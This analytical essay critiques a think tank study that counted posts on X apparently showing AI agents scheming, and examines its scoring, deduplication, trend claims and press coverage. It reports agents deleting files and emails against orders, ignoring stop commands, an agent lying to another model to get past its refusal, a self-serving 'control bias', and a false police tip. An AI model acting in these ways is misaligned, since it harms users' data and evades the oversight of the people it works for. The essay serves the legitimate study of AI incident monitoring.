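One screenshot of a disobedient agent is weak evidence, but people post thousands of them, and collecting them might reveal patterns that no single one can show. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has tried this. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that contained an image or a share link to an AI conversation, and counted those that seemed to show scheming. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work. The institute had also published Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with ape language, which the study cites among its reasons for looking outside the laboratory.

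Scheming has to be both covert and misaligned, meaning contrary to what the user or developer intended. The study counts a wider class of "scheming-related" behaviour, which needs to meet at least one of the two conditions. An agent can qualify by openly deleting the wrong files or by pretending to have run a test. The headline total of 698 incidents therefore covers more than scheming.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

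| Stage | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | X returns posts that mention AI, use a word for deceit, disobedience or alarm, and include an image or share link | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its images and scores it from 0 to 9; scores below 5 drop out | 895 posts |
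| Removing duplicates | Software and a manual review merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The search terms include "problem", "plan", "skynet" and "holy crap", and the screening model was prompted to rate a post higher when in doubt. The 183,420 posts are possible reports, and only about one in 200 scored 5 or more.

A score of 5 means that the post shows clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and that an innocent explanation is less plausible, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there is some doubt about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, and one, in which an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, scored 8. Raising the pass mark from 5 to 6 would have cut the total to 182.

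### The 52-post check

To test whether a model could do the scoring, the researchers had two expert reviewers score 52 posts with the same rubric. They averaged the two scores, after a discussion if the scores were more than two points apart, and compared nine models' scores with the averages. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

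The two reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their average, which the paper describes as exceeding human agreement. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because an average of two people's scores contains less error than either score alone. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a third reviewer of the same quality would score about 0.76 against the average, so the model was about as good as another expert. That is a respectable result, though the 0.77 is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts.

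The total of 698 depends on separating posts that score 4 from posts that score 5, which the agreement check barely tested. A disagreement between 4 and 5 lowers kappa only as much as one between 0 and 1, but it determines whether a post counts, and three quarters of the incidents are right at that cutoff.

False alarms are a bigger concern because there were so many posts to score. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 400, the 183,420 posts would produce about 460 false alarms, half of the 895. At that rate, a test on 52 irrelevant posts would have an 88% chance of showing no false alarms. People could check this fairly easily by reading a random hundred of the 895, but the paper reports a manual review only of the highest-scoring incidents and those that showed behaviours of special interest.

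### Removing duplicates

Famous cases produce many posts. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about a user whose OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of her emails and ignored her commands to stop.

The software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording overlapped at least slightly. This left 690 groups. The final review covered only groups of three or more posts and raised the total to 698, mostly by splitting groups the software had merged wrongly. The paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 among its software for "manual review", so the model that scored the posts seems to have helped with this step too.

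Some of the splits look wrong. The review counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although the paper describes one as "a later report" of a database deletion already on the list and another as "a follow-up report" of a wiped codebase. A third was a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion also appears to be the one that Fortune covered in July 2025, three months before the study period began, so the date of a post isn't always the date of the event. By contrast, the review counted 11 posts about Claude deleting a home directory as one incident, although they span 90 days.

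These errors probably change the total by a few per cent at most. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the true number of unique incidents could be slightly higher or lower.

### Fakes, exaggerations and mistakes

The paper names four ways a post could mislead. The transcript could be fake, so the scoring prompt has the model filter out promotions, scams, memes and jokes and rate how plausible the evidence is. The user could exaggerate or misdescribe what happened, so posts with unclear context score lower. The behaviour could be an ordinary error, so the prompt instructs the model to assume one when in doubt. The output could come from an experiment, so the model labels experiments and the researchers can leave them out.

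This should remove much of what made Moltbook famous, since the prompt also excludes long role-play about consciousness or "breaking free". But all four remedies are instructions to a model that receives only the post. Marta's three lines would give it no more information about the butler file than they would give any other stranger. A forger who wants to be believed will also avoid jokes and write something plausible. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents and suggest contacting the posters if a use of the data requires it.

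The paper's own examples show how hard these cases are to judge. One image seems to show a second model, whose job is to summarise Claude's reasoning, refusing to be deceived by Claude. The paper presents this as potential evidence of a new behaviour but says that nobody can verify the transcript. Other examples rest partly on confessions. In one, an agent confronted by a user about a technical recommendation admitted to a "control bias" in favour of keeping itself at the centre of the system. But a model asked an accusing question may well give the motive the question suggests, which would make the confession a prompted output. The paper warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, and confessions should be treated with at least as much caution.

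Transcripts are better evidence when something outside the text changed. For example, Claude Code destroyed a production system that held two and a half years of student submissions, and Google's Antigravity wiped a user's whole D: drive after an instruction to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misread instructions could explain the most serious harms better than scheming does.

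### Why the count rose

The main result is a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents. The researchers compared it with two other counts to rule out that the rise came only from people talking more about AI.

| Count on X | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | about 53,400 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

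The rise from 65 to 319 is far too large to be chance. The researchers also fit a trend to the daily counts and found growth of about 47% a month, or about 27% after controlling for the volume of screened and negative posts. Over the four months between the two periods, growth of 27% a month gives roughly a 2.6-fold rise instead of a fivefold one.

Neither trend shows what caused the growth. The count is a product of four quantities:

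incidents counted = runs × misbehaviour per run × share posted on X × share of those that the method counts

The number of bad transcripts that users post can rise because people run agents more, because agents misbehave more often, or because users post a larger share of the bad runs. If the number of agent runs tripled and users became 63% more likely to post a bad one, the count would be 4.9 times as high with no change in how any model behaves. Both figures are invented, but they are plausible for a period in which OpenClaw went from release to worldwide fame.

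More capable models could raise or lower the count. They make fewer clumsy mistakes, but people give them longer tasks and more access, and they are better at getting around blocked commands. The paper lists nine releases during the period, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November and GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and says the rise coincided with them. With so many releases in five months, almost any change would have coincided with some of them.

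The 1.7-fold comparison accounts for more people posting alarming things about AI, but not for a change in what they post. Someone using a coding agent can screenshot a log of commands, and the rubric scores a documented action higher than a chatbot's strange remark. So a shift from chatbots to agents would raise the number of incidents faster than the number of posts. Publicity could do the same by teaching users what a reportable incident looks like, and the study's last month includes the Shambaugh case.

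Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that all of these explanations are possible and call for work to tell them apart. A useful start would be to divide each product's monthly count by how much people used it that month. The paper doesn't give monthly counts for each product, and only the AI companies have the usage data.

### The July figures

The centre has kept counting through its Loss of Control Observatory, which logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), published by the same newspaper that day, describes the July total as a record.

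That record is strange, because the study had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If the Observatory still counts in the same way, June had only about half as many incidents as that period, and July returned to roughly the earlier level. July could still be the highest calendar month, since the 32 days were split between February and March, and the method may also have changed. Either way, "nearly doubled" describes a recovery from a low month at least as well as a trend. July was also the month of the Hugging Face attack, which gave users a reason to look for rogue behaviour and post it.

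The running total is also uncertain. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents "so far in 2026". 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a much more obscure source, gives a total of 1,664 since counting began, which would include cases from 2025.

### Why there is no rate

The study's numbers can't show how often AI schemes, because the 183,420 posts are ones that a model had already picked out as possibly alarming. Many of the posts that scored below 5 may describe no AI behaviour at all, and the millions of uneventful sessions that nobody posted about are missing. Some readers have still tried to calculate a rate. Bordoloi, a journalist in Mumbai, divided 698 by about 180,000 and got 0.39%, which he says would mean that AI shows no scheming 99.61% of the time. He partly recognises the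 problem, pointing out that the pool is skewed towards strange cases, and he is probably right that scheming's share of all interactions would be far lower.

He proposes a random sample of ordinary chats from, say, 100 users. Random sampling is right, but 100 users is too few. If each user contributed one chat and none showed scheming, the true rate could still be as much as 3%, which would be very high.

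His other main objection is that the word "scheming" implies human intent. The paper partly supports him. It calls the boundary between "bad at following instructions" and "pursuing different goals" inherently blurred, and says that scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any individual incident. But the evidence doesn't support his claim that all 698 cases were failures of capability or permission. In one of them, Claude Code asked Gemini to transcribe a video, and when Gemini refused, it rewrote the request to say that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments. That looks like competence, though it is debatable whether an agent that lies to another company's model to finish its user's task is misaligned with that user.

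Most cases probably never reach X, so the missing denominator doesn't mean that the problem is small. Many users don't post, some can't share their employer's logs, and others don't recognise what they are seeing. Users can't report behaviour that they don't notice, so a count of their reports is worst at finding successful concealment, the behaviour that most worries researchers who study scheming. If the count fell next year, it could mean that agents had become more honest or harder to catch.

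Companies' own records confirm that users miss some incidents. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating practice tasks on random web pages, with no user watching. Anthropic disclosed it in October, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. That number isn't comparable with 698, because the companies can search everything their agents did, including in tests.

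Anyone who knows the number of runs can calculate a rate. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents went beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, though this rate applies only to those tests.

### Drug reactions and news stories

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in the UK can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator. Nobody can confirm every report, but the regulator can still use a cluster of them to decide what to investigate.

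The analogy supports using the posts as a source of leads, but it is a much weaker basis for inferring a trend, because reports of a side effect can also rise when more people take the drug or a newspaper writes about it. A regulator can look up roughly how many people received a prescription, but outsiders have no equivalent figure for AI agents. Users might also gain followers by posting about a rogue agent on X, whereas patients gain none by reporting a rash. The researchers remove usernames before anyone reviews a post, which protects privacy but could hide commercial interests like those Harlan Stewart found behind two of the Moltbook screenshots.

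Most other monitors depend on journalists. The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation and road-crash records, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that it captured only a small fraction of their incidents. They say they built something else because news favours novel, emotional or deadly cases, and because entries can take weeks or months to appear. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new entries from May to July, about half of what the Observatory counted in July alone. The two differ in scope, though. One recent entry in the database concerns a person misusing a tool, a California police officer who used licence-plate cameras to track a woman. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* uses a language model to classify 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause and severity, so the same selection affects its results.

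The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also draws on news for its monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor groups reports from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The monitor also tracks AI news in general, which gives it a rough denominator. According to its home page on the OECD site, incidents have attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. These figures describe news coverage and reveal little about agents, but they show how easily the choice of denominator can reverse a trend.

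METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is closer in subject to the Observatory but far more selective. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. A short list that a few people have checked is better for studying how such cases happen, though it can't show a trend either.

### How the study was reported

In its launch statement, the centre gives the 4.9-fold rise and the two slower comparisons in the same paragraph, which SoylentNews reposted. In that paragraph, the centre then says that the surge coincided with a wave of more capable models, but doesn't mention that reporting habits may have changed.

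The American news site Common Dreams turned the count into a rate, writing that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often" as in October. It also said Gemini manipulated a user "like a jealous partner" when the user showed it another AI's work. According to the paper's entry for that transcript, the user appears to have prompted Gemini to take a mocking tone, but Common Dreams doesn't mention this. At least two of the posts in the article, including the one about Gemini's jealousy, come from accounts sharing someone else's screenshot.

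MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gives the number of transcripts as "over 18,000", a tenth of the real figure. Anyone who repeated Bordoloi's division with that number would get nearly 4%. The article also calls Shambaugh the agent's "human controller", which makes it appear that the agent rebelled against its operator, when it had quarrelled with a stranger. In August, PhoneArena reported the July figures, which a think tank had produced, as a call by "UK regulators" for emergency measures.

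A Royal Australian Air Force learning page repeats the July figure with more of its context. It notes that social media gives only a partial picture and asks students to discuss such posts as evidence.

The OECD monitor then filed news coverage of the study as an incident, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Five months later it did the same with coverage of the July count, in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A count of the monitor's entries therefore includes the study's nearly 700 cases as one incident and the 300 or so from July as another.
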